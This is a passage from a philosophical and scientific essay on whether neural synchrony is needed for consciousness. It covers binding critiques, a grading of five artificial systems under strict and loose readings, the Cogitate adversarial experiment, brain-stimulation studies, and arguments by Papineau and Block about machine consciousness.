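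Shadlen and Movshon called the binding hypothesis "untenable". They objected that it describes how the brain signals that features belong together, but not how the brain determines which features do. They also doubted that neurons could detect the signal. A neuron can pick out synchronous spikes only if spikes rarely coincide by chance. In their example, a neuron has ten inputs that each fire at random ten times a second. After any one spike, three more arrive within 5 milliseconds only 1.4% of the time, so a cluster of four is unlikely to be due to chance.

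A real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it fires. If the number is 300, a neuron that fires ten times a second receives 3,000 spikes a second, or 15 in every 5 milliseconds, so nearly every spike coincides with others. Wiring the neuron to respond to only one group of inputs would solve this problem, but it would dedicate the neuron to one combination of features, which the hypothesis was meant to avoid.

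This difficulty doesn't apply to artificial networks, which could bind by synchrony even if no brain does. GASPnet's program, for example, compares two phases directly, so chance coincidences don't affect the result.

Roelfsema, who co-wrote the cat experiment with Singer, goes further in *Solving the binding problem* (2023) and now argues that synchrony has nothing to do with binding. On this view, the brain binds an object's features when the neurons that represent them all raise their firing rates, which it can do for only one object at a time. In one experiment, monkeys mentally traced one of two curves from a fixation point to its end. V1 neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronous than neurons responding to different curves, and in one of the three monkeys they weren't synchronous at all. But neurons responding to the traced curve fired more, and the increase spread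 along the curve.

In another experiment, researchers used light to make V1 neurons fire in mice. The mice detected a burst packed into a few milliseconds no better than the same number of spikes spread over 100 milliseconds. In recordings from area MT, according to *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?* (2005), synchrony between spikes hardly depended on whether features belonged together. Gamma synchrony in field potentials was sometimes stronger for grouped features, but the difference was small compared with the variation between recording sites.

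Defenders of synchrony have some replies. When an earlier study of monkeys also found no extra synchrony within a figure, Engel and colleagues replied that nobody should expect V1 to solve the binding problem alone. The same reply applies to the curve experiment, but not to the recordings from MT. The mice only had to detect activity, not decide which features belonged together. Roelfsema also accepts that coincident spikes help to fire a neuron whose voltage is far below its threshold, and his case against slower rhythms rests mainly on alpha, which some people barely have, rather than on the beta synchrony in Gaillard's patients.

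The dispute continues. In Medical Xpress's *How does our brain create a coherent image* (2023), Roelfsema complains that many scientists still believe a theory the field has known for years to be incorrect. By contrast, in *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, Gansel treats millisecond-scale synchrony as functionally important and explains it as a natural result of how connections between neurons change with the timing of their spikes.

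The evidence against binding by gamma synchrony within V1 is fairly strong, but these experiments didn't test whether awareness needs synchrony between distant areas. Still, if Roelfsema is right about binding, an ordinary network that boosts the features of one object at a time would resemble the brain more closely than KomplexNet does.

### Five systems and ten readings

Suppose synchrony matters to consciousness in some way. Each of the five open questions has many possible answers, but comparing a strict one with a loose one is enough to show how much the verdict on a network depends on the answer.

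| Question | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which frequencies? | 30–100 cycles a second | Any frequency, or none |
| How long and how strongly? | Synchrony has to form and dissolve by itself while the input stays the same | A stable relation is enough, however long it lasts |
| How many units, how far apart? | Units in separate modules with different functions | Any two or more units |
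| Which quantity? | The phase of an oscillation | Any quantity, even one that doesn't oscillate |
| Is a stored phase enough? | No, something physical has to oscillate | Yes, a stored number is enough |

Five questions with two readings each give 32 combinations, but 12 of these are contradictory. A theory that counts quantities that don't oscillate (the loose reading of quantity) can't also require a frequency of 30 to 100 Hz or a physical oscillation. So of the 16 combinations with that reading, only the four that are also loose about frequency and stored phases are consistent. Some of the 20 consistent combinations are still odd. For example, a theory could accept stored phases but require 30 to 100 Hz, in which case the speed of the processor would matter.

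The five systems below are simplified so that every question has a definite answer.

- The Kuramoto network is a program on a graphics processor, with one module for colour and one for motion. Its phases run at about 40 Hz. The natural frequencies are slightly too far apart to lock, so the units keep synchronising and drifting apart. This combination of features is hypothetical.
- The transformer is a standard language model, whose tokens come to point in similar directions.
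- The Continuous Thought Machine multiplies the activity histories of its units. The resulting values change from step to step while the image stays the same.
- The analogue chip has 45 identical ring oscillators. They run far above 100 Hz and stay locked until the run ends.
- The three coupled units are electronic circuits on a breadboard, connected in a ring. They oscillate in step at 40 Hz for as long as the power is on.

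All five systems pass every loose reading. The table shows their results on the strict readings, and the last column gives the number of consistent combinations of readings on which each system meets the whole condition.

| System | Frequency | Duration | Units | Quantity | Stored phase | Combinations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto network | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | 12 of 20 |
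| Transformer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | 1 of 20 |
| Continuous Thought Machine | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | 2 of 20 |
| Analogue chip | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | 3 of 20 |
| Three coupled units | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | 5 of 20 |

Some combinations are much more plausible than others, so the counts aren't probabilities. A few entries are also debatable. For instance, training might make the Continuous Thought Machine's units specialise enough to count as separate modules.

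Changing one requirement can reverse the verdict on the Kuramoto network. The network meets the condition if a theorist accepts stored phases in place of a physical oscillation, even if the theorist is strict about everything else. The same network fails if the theorist requires the oscillation to be physical.

If the theorist accepts stored phases again but someone moves the program to a faster processor, the frequency rises to 250 Hz and the network fails. It passes again if the theorist drops the frequency requirement. If a programmer then gives all the units the same natural frequency, they lock permanently, and the network fails unless the theorist also accepts permanent synchrony. This fast, locked version passes under 4 of the 20 combinations, compared with 12 for the original.

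### Verdicts that hold on every reading

Philosophers can reason with vague terms using supervaluation, a method Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975. For example, no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but we could make the word "bald" exact by choosing a number, and many choices would be acceptable. Under supervaluation, a claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its terms exact, false if it fails on every one, and neither true nor false otherwise.

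A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line between bald and not bald. A man with 5,000 hairs may be neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald, but he is still either bald or not bald, because that is true wherever we draw the line.

If all 20 combinations are acceptable, none of the five systems gets a definite verdict, because each passes the loosest combination and fails the strictest. A switched-off computer fails all 20. An engineer could build a system that passes all 20 by putting 40 Hz circuits in two modules, one driven by a colour detector and one by a motion detector, with natural frequencies slightly too far apart to lock. This system might need only a handful of components, so even the strictest combination leaves out much of what the theorists probably had in mind.

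We can compare some of the systems without answering the open questions, even though the verdict on each system depends on the answers. Every combination of answers that admits the transformer also admits the other four systems, so the transformer has the weakest case of the five. Similarly, every combination that admits the analogue chip also admits the three coupled units.

For each question, the table shows how many systems would get a determinate verdict if that question alone were settled. Comparing these counts shows which question blocks the most verdicts.

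| Question settled | Verdicts if the answer is strict | Verdicts if the answer is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 3 fail | None |
| Duration | 3 fail | None |
| Units | 4 fail | None |
| Quantity | 2 fail | 1 passes |
| Stored phase | 3 fail | 1 passes |

By this count, the biggest obstacle is the question of how many units must take part and how far apart they must be, since a strict answer would settle every case except the Kuramoto network. That is only slightly more cases than the next question would settle, and the difference disappears if the Continuous Thought Machine's units count as specialised. For networks that run on ordinary processors, the question of whether a stored phase is enough matters more, because a strict answer would exclude all of them, however their units are arranged.

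Supervaluation uses only acceptable readings of a theory, and clear cases can show that some readings are unacceptable. Gaillard's patients were conscious of the words they could read, but those words increased long-distance synchrony in the beta band, not the gamma band. If synchrony is necessary, its frequency range probably has to include beta. If synchrony is sufficient, the loose reading of units makes three synchronised neurons conscious, as in the small network argument, and hardly anyone accepts that.

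Once both readings are excluded, the transformer, the Continuous Thought Machine, the analogue chip and the three coupled units all definitely fail. The verdict on the Kuramoto network then depends only on whether a stored phase counts.

However, the two exclusions rest on different claims. The patients count against a gamma requirement only if synchrony is necessary for consciousness, and the three neurons count against the loose reading of units only if it is sufficient. If synchrony is only necessary, three neurons can meet the condition without being conscious. So the argument that the four systems aren't conscious requires both claims, and a theory that makes both would still have to explain why people lose consciousness during synchronous seizures.

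### The same problem in other theories

Other theories of consciousness also leave much open. The philosopher Henry Shevlin described the general difficulty in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). A theory based on humans identifies consciousness with some mechanism, but other animals and machines are unlikely to have exactly that mechanism. The specificity problem is how to describe the mechanism so that the theory also applies to them.

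de Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, illustrates this with global workspace theory. Perhaps any brain-wide sharing of information is enough, or perhaps the information also has to reach systems for planning and speech. The evidence from humans fits both. With synchrony, the problem has several dimensions. The analogue chip passes the strict reading of stored phases and fails the one on frequency, while the Kuramoto network does the opposite, so no single scale from detailed to abstract puts them in order.

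Better evidence from humans might not help much in judging artificial networks, because of what Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, calls the dilemma of demandingness. A demanding sufficient condition for consciousness can be supported by strong evidence from people, who can report their experiences, but few if any other systems will meet it. A less demanding condition covers more systems but has less evidence to support it.

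A detailed account of what happens when a healthy adult reads a word might include synchrony at a particular frequency between specialised areas of cortex, a working memory and the ability to report the word. No existing network fits the whole account. If a theorist drops the requirements for a cortex, a particular frequency and physical oscillations, some networks begin to qualify. But everyone in the experiments had a cortex with physical oscillations, so their reports can't show whether consciousness requires either.

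Birch also describes a more cautious interpretation, which treats a theory as an account of how conscious and unconscious processing differ in healthy adult humans. Under this interpretation, a synchrony theory has no implications for any of the five systems, and we don't need to choose between the readings. Engel and colleagues based their claim about awareness on recordings from animals and people, and it would fit a similar interpretation that covers brains in general.

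In reply to Shevlin and Birch, de Weerd argues that theorists don't have to find one exact condition for consciousness. They can keep several interpretations of a theory, derive a marker from each, and decide how strongly each marker suggests consciousness. In de Weerd's example, a system with a workspace very similar to the human one gets a probability of 0.9, and a system that merely shares information gets 0.2.

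One could adapt this to synchrony by giving each reading a probability. A theorist who thinks there is a 60% chance that stored phases count would give the Kuramoto network a 60% chance of meeting the condition, since it meets every other requirement. The transformer meets the condition only if the loose answers about quantity, duration and units are all right. If each independently has a 50% chance of being right, the transformer's chance is 12.5%. At 10% each, it falls to 0.1%.

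This gives a usable answer where supervaluation gives none, but the answer's reliability depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. De Weerd leaves such judgements to experts and treats their calibration as an open problem. Meeting the condition may also be weak evidence of consciousness. According to de Weerd, meeting only a necessary condition gives very little reason to think a system is conscious, and Engel and colleagues claim at most that synchrony is necessary.

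Two assessments from 2026 handle imprecise theories in different ways. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) describe 13 theories and perspectives by the features each treats as evidence, instead of choosing an exact version of each. Experts judge how likely a system is to have various more specific properties, and the model averages the results across the perspectives, giving more weight to those that experts find more plausible. The evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. This approach moves some of the imprecision into the experts' answers. Shiller and colleagues note that some answers depend on what an expert thinks it takes to really have a property. Chandaria and colleagues instead weight five levels of description, from a system's outward behaviour to its relationship with its environment,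 by how likely each is to be the one that matters for consciousness. Their illustrative estimates for current language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on these weights and on how one reads the evidence. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and that it isn't an empirical range for the probability of consciousness.

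## What experiments on brains can and cannot settle

Assigning probabilities lets a theorist keep several readings of a theory at once. A theorist can instead choose one reading before an experiment and accept the result. No synchrony theory has been tested this way yet, but two rival theories have, and both made exact predictions about synchrony.

### Fixing the values in advance

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supporters of the two theories designed with neutral researchers, as the Cogitate Consortium. Global workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central role in consciousness. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect the relevant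 network to lie mainly at the back of the brain. Both sides agreed in advance on what would count as a failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

The experimenters scanned 120 of the 256 participants with MRI, recorded the brain activity of 102 with magnetic sensors, and used electrodes inside the brain to record from the other 34, who had epilepsy. Participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Every picture was easy to see, so the experiment compared different experiences with one another rather than comparing seeing with failing to see.

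The first prediction was about where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A program using recordings from the patients' electrodes could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from the back of the brain and about 70% from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. These results were consistent with both theories. But the prefrontal recordings gave no information about which way a face was turned, although the patients could see it.

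The second prediction was about how the brain sustains an experience. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture was visible, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts at the predicted times, though many responded when the picture appeared.

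The third prediction was about synchrony. The table gives the values that the two sides fixed and what the electrodes inside the brain recorded.

| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Face- or object-selective areas and V1/V2 | Face- or object-selective areas and prefrontal cortex |
| Band | Gamma | Gamma or beta |
| Time | Throughout the experience | 0.3–0.5 seconds after the picture appears |
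| Agreed measure | Pairwise phase consistency | Pairwise phase consistency |
| Result on the agreed measure | Early and brief, at 2–25 Hz only | None in the predicted window |
| Result on a later, exploratory measure | Brief for objects, scarce for faces | Present in gamma, in the predicted window |

Pairwise phase consistency compares every trial with every other trial:

pairwise phase consistency = (2 / N(N − 1)) Σ cos(θⱼ − θₖ), summed over all pairs of trials

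Here θⱼ is the phase difference between two sites on trial j, and N is the number of trials. If the phase differences on four trials are 0°, 0°, 90° and 90°, two of the six pairs of trials match and contribute 1 each, while the other four contribute 0. The average is 0.33, compared with a phase-locking value of 0.71 for the same trials. The new measure has the advantage that random phases give 0 on average, however few trials there are, but it shares the limits of other measures taken across trials.

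Much of the synchrony that did appear came from the brain's direct response to the picture. Two areas that receive the same input can stay in step even if neither affects the other.

The exploratory measure was whether the strength of activity in two areas rose and fell together after that direct response was subtracted. The recordings fit workspace theory on this measure, although the theory had failed on the agreed one. So the choice of measure changed the outcome for one theory within a single data set. The later result doesn't count as a pass, because the experimenters turned to the exploratory measure after the agreed one had supported neither theory.

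### What the missing synchrony shows

Ferrante and colleagues call the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, which holds that the activity and connections of a network specify what a person experiences. There are several objections to this. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and large electrodes give noisy estimates of phase. The experiment also tested the theory's prediction about location in the brain, not its mathematical core, so a supporter could drop the prediction and keep the core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories.

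The shortage of electrodes can't fully explain the failure to find the predicted gamma synchrony, because the magnetic recordings covered V1 and V2 in 65 people and also favoured its absence. But magnetic sensors detect gamma less well than electrodes in the brain do, and the statistical evidence for an absence was modest. The electrode data were at most about five times as probable without such synchrony as with it. The results make sustained gamma synchrony less likely but don't rule it out.

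The result provides little evidence for or against synchrony theories. Ferrante and colleagues point out that synchrony theory doesn't share the prediction it tested, and Singer and Melloni expect synchrony to come in brief bursts. The analysis also compared trials with faces to trials with objects, so any synchrony that accompanies all seen pictures equally would have cancelled out.

Still, Singer and Melloni could make an equally exact prediction. They could name two areas, a band of 30 to 80 Hz, a window of 150 to 300 milliseconds and a minimum difference in pairwise phase consistency between seen and unseen words, and say in advance that a smaller difference would count against them. Animal experiments could also test a prediction about spikes, which the Cogitate recordings could not do because they included no single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated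 information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

### Changing synchrony from outside

To find out whether synchrony contributes to an experience or only accompanies it, experimenters have to change the synchrony and see whether perception changes.

Helfrich, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Selective Modulation of Interhemispheric Functional Connectivity by HD-tACS Shapes Perception*, did this by passing a weak 40 Hz current through the scalp over both hemispheres. The currents on the two sides peaked together in one condition and were half a cycle apart in the other.

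People meanwhile watched an ambiguous display, which *Modulating Brain Oscillations to Drive Brain Function* describes. Two dots at opposite corners of an imaginary square alternate with two dots at the other corners. People see the dots jump either sideways or up and down, and the direction they see switches from time to time although the display doesn't change. For someone looking at the centre, vertical motion stays within one half of the visual field, but sideways motion crosses between the halves, so the two hemispheres have to combine their signals.

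In-phase stimulation strengthened gamma synchrony between the hemispheres, and opposite-phase stimulation weakened it. People saw more sideways motion during in-phase stimulation than during opposite-phase stimulation. This is better evidence that synchrony plays a causal role than any recording, but the stimulation also weakened alpha rhythms, so synchrony was not the only thing that changed.

An earlier experiment by Strüber and colleagues, described in *Transcranial alternating current stimulation*, agrees only in part. Stimulation at 40 Hz and opposite phases reduced perceived sideways motion compared with a sham treatment, but in-phase stimulation and stimulation at 6 Hz had no effect. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations* reports that the results likely disagree because, according to models of the current, in-phase stimulation reached different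 parts of the visual cortex in the two experiments.

These experiments bear on whether a constant lag counts as synchrony. Both kinds of stimulation impose a constant phase difference, 0° in one and 180° in the other. If the neurons followed the current, the phase-locking value would be 1 in both conditions, and only the strict sense of synchrony would distinguish them. The difference in what people saw would then suggest that the size of the lag matters, at least for combining signals across the hemispheres.

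But neurons may not follow the current. In 2018 György Buzsáki's group measured currents in human cadavers and found that skin, soft tissue and skull kept about three quarters of the applied current from reaching the brain. Other researchers reported in 2019 that some effects of such stimulation on movement come from nerves in the skin. Experiments on monkeys have since shown that the stimulation can shift the timing of spikes, but an effect on perception doesn't prove that the current acted directly on the cortex.

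The behavioural results are also mixed. Bland, Mattingley and Sale (2018), in *No Evidence for Phase-Specific Effects of 40 Hz HD–tACS*, asked people to follow several moving objects at once, which should also require the hemispheres to cooperate. Whether the stimulation was in phase made no detectable difference to performance. *The Predictive Value of Individual Electric Field Modeling* used a listening task and found no direct relation between the estimated strength of the field in a person's brain and how well that person did. The field had only an indirect effect, through changes in the connection between the hemispheres.

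Some of the inconsistency may come from differences between people. In *Intrinsic 40Hz-phase asymmetries predict tACS effects during conscious auditory perception*, Meier, Nolte and colleagues (2019) stimulated 26 people at 40 Hz, with a half-cycle lag between the hemispheres, while each ear heard a different sound. Each person's existing phase pattern helped predict the effect of the stimulation. The same current might push one person's hemispheres out of step and leave another's almost unchanged.

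With better control of the current, experimenters could narrow four of the gaps in synchrony theories. They could compare 20, 40 and 60 Hz to find the relevant frequency band, interrupt synchrony after one, two or five cycles to find the minimum duration, weaken it in steps to look for a threshold, and target different pairs of areas to find out whether distance or function matters. They would also need stimuli that people sometimes fail to see, because in the experiments with dots everyone was conscious throughout, and the current at most changed which motion they saw.

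### Properties that occur together in brains

Suppose this research succeeds completely, and shows that people see a word only if two areas of their cortex synchronise at 20 to 50 Hz for at least three cycles. Every trial would then fit all of these statements:

- Seeing requires synchrony at 20 to 50 cycles a second.
- Seeing requires synchrony whose cycle is a certain number of times longer than the time constants of the parts.
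- Seeing requires spikes that coincide.
- Seeing requires electric fields that rise and fall together.
- Seeing requires a stable phase relation, whether or not anything physical oscillates.

The brains tested would meet all five conditions or none, but a machine can meet some without the others. A 40,000 Hz rhythm on BrainScaleS fails the first condition but can meet the second, and KomplexNet meets only the fifth.

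More trials of the same kind wouldn't help. If two statements predict the same reports on every trial, the data change the probability of both by the same factor. Someone who starts out thinking the second statement is twice as likely as the first will still think so after a million trials.

The philosopher David Papineau gives a general form of this argument in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* He supposes scientists have found a physical property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it. Some structural property, which describes how the parts are organised but not what they are made of, will fit those reports equally well. There may be several such properties, at the level of cells, circuits or computations.

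Papineau argues that testing a being with the structure but not the physical property, such as a silicon copy of a person, would not settle which of the two constitutes pain. The copy's organisation guarantees that it behaves as a person would, so it will say "I am in pain" when someone pricks it with a pin, whether or not it feels anything. To know whether its words are a report of pain, we would already have to know which property constitutes pain.

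Papineau argues that other people's reports are different because people also resemble one another physically. If consciousness depends on physical properties, two people who are alike in the relevant ones have similar experiences. This reason weakens as the physical resemblance does, and it would weaken even for a person whose pain circuits had been replaced by silicon.

### An unknowable fact or no fact

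Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, makes a similar argument about Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Block supposes that Data matches people in everything common sense knows about the mind, but runs on mechanisms fundamentally different from neurons. The match is a reason to think Data is conscious, and learning what Data is made of undermines that reason without showing that Data isn't conscious. Block concludes that we have no good grounds for believing either answer and no idea what such grounds would be.

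Block uses oscillation as an example. Research might show that human consciousness involves certain oscillations and that silicon creatures can have them too. The problem would then return for creatures that behave like us but lack those oscillations. For synchrony theories, it arises even sooner, because we would first have to decide whether an oscillation in silicon is the same kind as one in a human brain.

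Block doubts that we could have good reason to believe a theory that avoids the choice by saying that consciousness is either synchrony in neurons or its counterpart in a chip, though he allows that such a theory could be true. Water freezes by forming a crystal lattice, while molten glass hardens without one. Scientists prefer to explain these separately rather than as a single process of "either forming a lattice or hardening without one". Similarly, if the mechanisms in brains and chips were very different, we would have no reason to treat them as one phenomenon unless we already knew that both produced experience.

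Prinz, whose theory ties consciousness to gamma synchrony in brains, argued in *Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience* (2003) that we can't know whether a conscious computer is possible. In people, a psychological process and a neural process occur together, and we can't find out which level consciousness depends on. A machine that copied only the psychological process would behave the same way whichever level mattered.

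Block and Prinz both think that whether the machine is conscious is a real question, and that we don't know the answer. Prinz thinks we couldn't confirm, even in principle, that it is conscious. Block says only that we have no conception yet of what would count as evidence, and that we may acquire one.

Papineau thinks science misses nothing here, because there is no definite fact to find. Our concept of pain refers to something in people, but the concept doesn't determine whether that is the physical property or the structural one. Times Higher Education's *No way into Moggy's mind*, a review of an earlier book by Papineau, explains that on this view not even an omniscient God could say whether a silicon copy is conscious. The uncertainty comes from the concept, as it does when we ask whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

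If Papineau is right, a theorist can decide that stored phases count, or that they don't, without making a factual mistake. On Block's view, one of those decisions may well be wrong, and a machine may be in pain that nobody can detect.

Block rejects Papineau's conclusion, arguing that our ignorance doesn't show that there is nothing to know. He also argues that a new definition wouldn't settle the matter. We can settle whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, counts as water by stipulating that "water" covers only ordinary water. But if we stipulate that "conscious" covers only creatures with neurons, we can still ask whether Data feels anything.

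That is hard to dismiss, because it does seem that Data either feels something or doesn't. But a materialist like Papineau can ask where this conviction comes from. If pain is just some material property, and Data has one of the two candidate properties but not the other, there is nothing further for him to have or lack. I find neither reply decisive.

 

### Cooling, drugs and implants

Some of the candidate properties can separate in a brain, at least slightly, though the argument assumes they never do. The table shows two ways of slowing the gamma rhythm, taking the length of a cycle as the inhibition time plus the membrane time. The first is to cool the brain by 5 °C, assuming this slows every process by the same factor of about 1.4. The second is to give a drug that prolongs inhibition by half.

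| | Inhibition | Membrane | Frequency | Cycle ÷ inhibition | Cycle ÷ membrane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 ms | 15 ms | 40 Hz | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Cooled | 14 ms | 21 ms | 28 Hz | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Drug | 15 ms | 15 ms | 33 Hz | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Cooling changes the absolute frequency but not the ratios. People with a body temperature of 32 °C are usually still conscious, though often confused. If their gamma rhythms ran at 28 Hz and they could still describe what they saw, a theory with a strict minimum of 30 Hz would imply that they were talking without being conscious. A determined theorist could accept that, since the reports alone don't refute it. But the cold brain has the same cells and circuits, so Papineau's reason for trusting other people's reports still mostly applies.

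In practice the separation would be less clean. Different processes slow by different amounts, and the result would not rule out a theory whose band extends down to beta, because 28 Hz is within beta. Surgeons could lower the temperature further by cooling a small patch of cortex while operating on an awake patient, as they have already done to study the timing of speech.

The drug changes the two ratios in opposite directions, so it could help show which time constant matters. But drugs that prolong inhibition also tend to make people drowsy, so an experimenter would have to find a dose that slows the rhythm without otherwise impairing perception.

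Differences between species are larger, but they provide weaker evidence because animals cannot describe their experience. Mice and macaques, for example, produce gamma rhythms with different circuits, but neither can report what it experiences. A monkey can learn to pull a lever when it sees a target, but Papineau would say that this shows what the monkey can distinguish, not what it feels.

None of these methods separates a physical oscillation from a stored phase, which would take an implant. The implant would be a digital device that replaces a group of oscillating neurons, calculates their phase, and stimulates their neighbours exactly when the neurons would have. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals, so the patient would say the same things. This would show that the patient's reports don't depend on the physical oscillation, but it wouldn't show whether the experience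 does.

A change in what the patient reports would be more informative. If the device kept the phase relations but ran at a different frequency, and the patient stopped seeing part of the visual field, then phase relations alone would not be enough for sight in that brain. Experiments with implants can therefore provide evidence against loose readings more easily than against strict ones.

The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that unchanged reports are also some evidence. Suppose a patient's neurons were replaced one by one while their reports stayed the same. If experience depended on the neurons, it would fade or vanish while an otherwise rational patient went on sincerely describing vivid colours. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own experience. This is a reason to favour the structural reading, but a believer in the physical reading can answer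 that the patient couldn't notice the loss, because noticing it would require some part of the brain to behave differently.

Block considers a more direct test, in which someone connects their brain to Data's and seems to see through Data's eyes. He thinks this might be evidence that Data is conscious, but not enough to justify believing it, because the person's brain could be supplying whatever Data's lacks. The same doubt applies to an implant surrounded by living neurons.

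Discovering laws of consciousness in people and checking whether a machine obeys them also wouldn't settle whether the machine is conscious. Block's example is the rule that perceived brightness is proportional to the energy of the light raised to a fixed exponent. If the android Data's responses broke this rule, it might mean that Data isn't conscious, or only that the rule describes neurons rather than consciousness in general. The same question arises if a machine lacks a gamma rhythm, and an experimenter could answer it only by already knowing whether a system without that rhythm is conscious.

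## Deriving the missing values from function or from a general law

If experiments on people can't separate properties that always occur together in brains, a theorist who wants to judge a machine needs another source for the missing values. The theorist could work them out from what synchrony does in the brain, propose a law that covers all matter, or describe an architecture of consciousness that engineers could copy.

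### What it takes to judge any system

Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, call a theory universal if it can determine whether any system is conscious from a full description of how the system changes over time. The description might be a table of the probabilities of moving between states, or an equation of motion with a noise term. The theory should also identify which part of the system is conscious and, ideally, what its experience is like.

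The noisy version of Kuramoto's equation is already a description of this kind. So for a network that runs on it, the missing piece is a rule for deciding from the equation whether the network is conscious.

Kanai and Fujisawa add that the verdict must depend on an intrinsic property, one that a system has regardless of how an observer interprets it. Feedback between units is an example. It is less clear whether KomplexNet's stored phases qualify. To find them in a computer's memory, someone has to know which bits belong to which unit and read them as angles, and under a different code the same bits would give different phases. A defender could reply that the program fixes the code, because it takes sines of these numbers. But no synchrony theory includes a rule for finding phases in this way. A voltage needs less interpretation, although an experimenter still has to choose a filter before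 calculating its phase.

A universal theory need not imply that everything is conscious, or that materials are irrelevant. A theory that restricts consciousness to biological neurons would still be universal if it defined exactly what a neuron is. Kanai and Fujisawa accept that a theory can be useful without being universal, for instance in predicting whether an anaesthetised patient feels pain.

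*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) proposes four tests. The first is whether a theory explains cases with a conscious and an unconscious version, such as masked words. Theories that equate consciousness with binding do badly on this test, because hidden stimuli can affect people's responses as whole objects, which suggests that the brain binds parts without awareness. Singer and Melloni's theory does better, because its main evidence compares seen and unseen words.

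The second test is the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback, an engineer can build one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. KomplexNet's first layer, for example, updates its phases 15 times. The engineer could replace it with 15 successive layers that each perform one update. The outputs would be identical, but no unit would adjust its phase over time. If a theory counts only the original network as conscious, no experiment comparing their outputs could support it. Doerig and colleagues think this puts such theories outside science unless their supporters can explain how experiments could test them. Some researchers have published replies to this argument.

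The third test includes the small network argument and its counterpart for large networks, which is that a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious. The fourth concerns which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Doerig and colleagues' example is the theory that links consciousness to loops between thalamus and cortex. Someone who thinks that animals without a thalamus are conscious can say that these animals have an equivalent, but must then specify which shared properties matter.

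The last two tests are hard to pass together, because a theory with a loose definition of synchrony would count three neurons as conscious, while one with a very detailed definition would apply only to people. Kanai and Fujisawa consider even the fourth test too lenient, because Doerig and colleagues judge that global workspace theory passes it, although nobody has defined a workspace mathematically.

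Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, recommends working out theories on very small systems. Supporters of integrated information theory routinely do this with three to six units that are either on or off. Toy models can't confirm a theory, but they can show whether it is coherent and what it implies. For example, they show that, under integrated information theory, silent neurons can contribute to experience, a prediction researchers are now testing.

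A threshold for synchrony doesn't by itself fix the boundary of a group. In a toy model, three oscillators, A, B and C, form a row in which only neighbours are connected, with a coupling of 1. A's natural frequency is 0.42 above B's, and C's is 0.42 below it. They settle with A about 25° ahead of B and B about 25° ahead of C. If a theorist counts two units as synchronised when their phases are within 30°, then A is synchronised with B, and B with C, but A isn't synchronised with C. There could be one conscious group of three, or two conscious pairs that share B.

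### Values from what synchrony does

Inputs that arrive together are more likely to make a neuron fire, as *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* explains. If synchrony matters for this reason, how close the inputs must be depends on how long the receiving neuron holds on to each one. In an earlier example, each spike raised a neuron's voltage by 1 unit, the increase faded with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the neuron fired at 1.5 units. For two spikes to make it fire, the second must arrive before the effect of the first falls below 0.5:

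exp(−gap / 10 ms) ≥ 0.5, so the gap can be at most 10 ms × ln 2 = 6.9 ms

A gap of about 6.9 milliseconds is 100° of a cycle at 40 Hz. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the gap can be 13.9 milliseconds, which is more than half a cycle, so the neuron would fire whatever the phase difference.

The same reasoning limits the frequency. If two inputs keep firing half a cycle apart, each spike adds to what is left of all the earlier ones, and the voltage climbs towards

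1 / (1 − r)

where r is the fraction of a spike's effect that remains after half a cycle. The neuron stays silent only if r is below one third. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, this requires a frequency below about 45 Hz, and with 20 milliseconds, below about 23 Hz. In a faster rhythm, the neuron fires whether the inputs are in phase or not, so synchrony makes no difference to whether it fires.

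Artificial units have windows too. A simple spiking unit might keep 80% of its potential from one update to the next. A complex-valued unit might add two arrows of length 1 and respond if their sum has a length of at least 1.5. The table uses a threshold of 1.5 throughout.

| Receiver | Largest gap at which two inputs make it respond | Shortest cycle at which inputs half a cycle apart leave it silent |
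|---|---|---|
| Neuron, time constant 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 22 ms |
| Neuron, time constant 20 ms | 13.9 ms | 44 ms |
| Spiking unit that keeps 80% per update | 3 updates | 10 updates |
| Complex-valued unit | 83° | No limit; the phases need not move |

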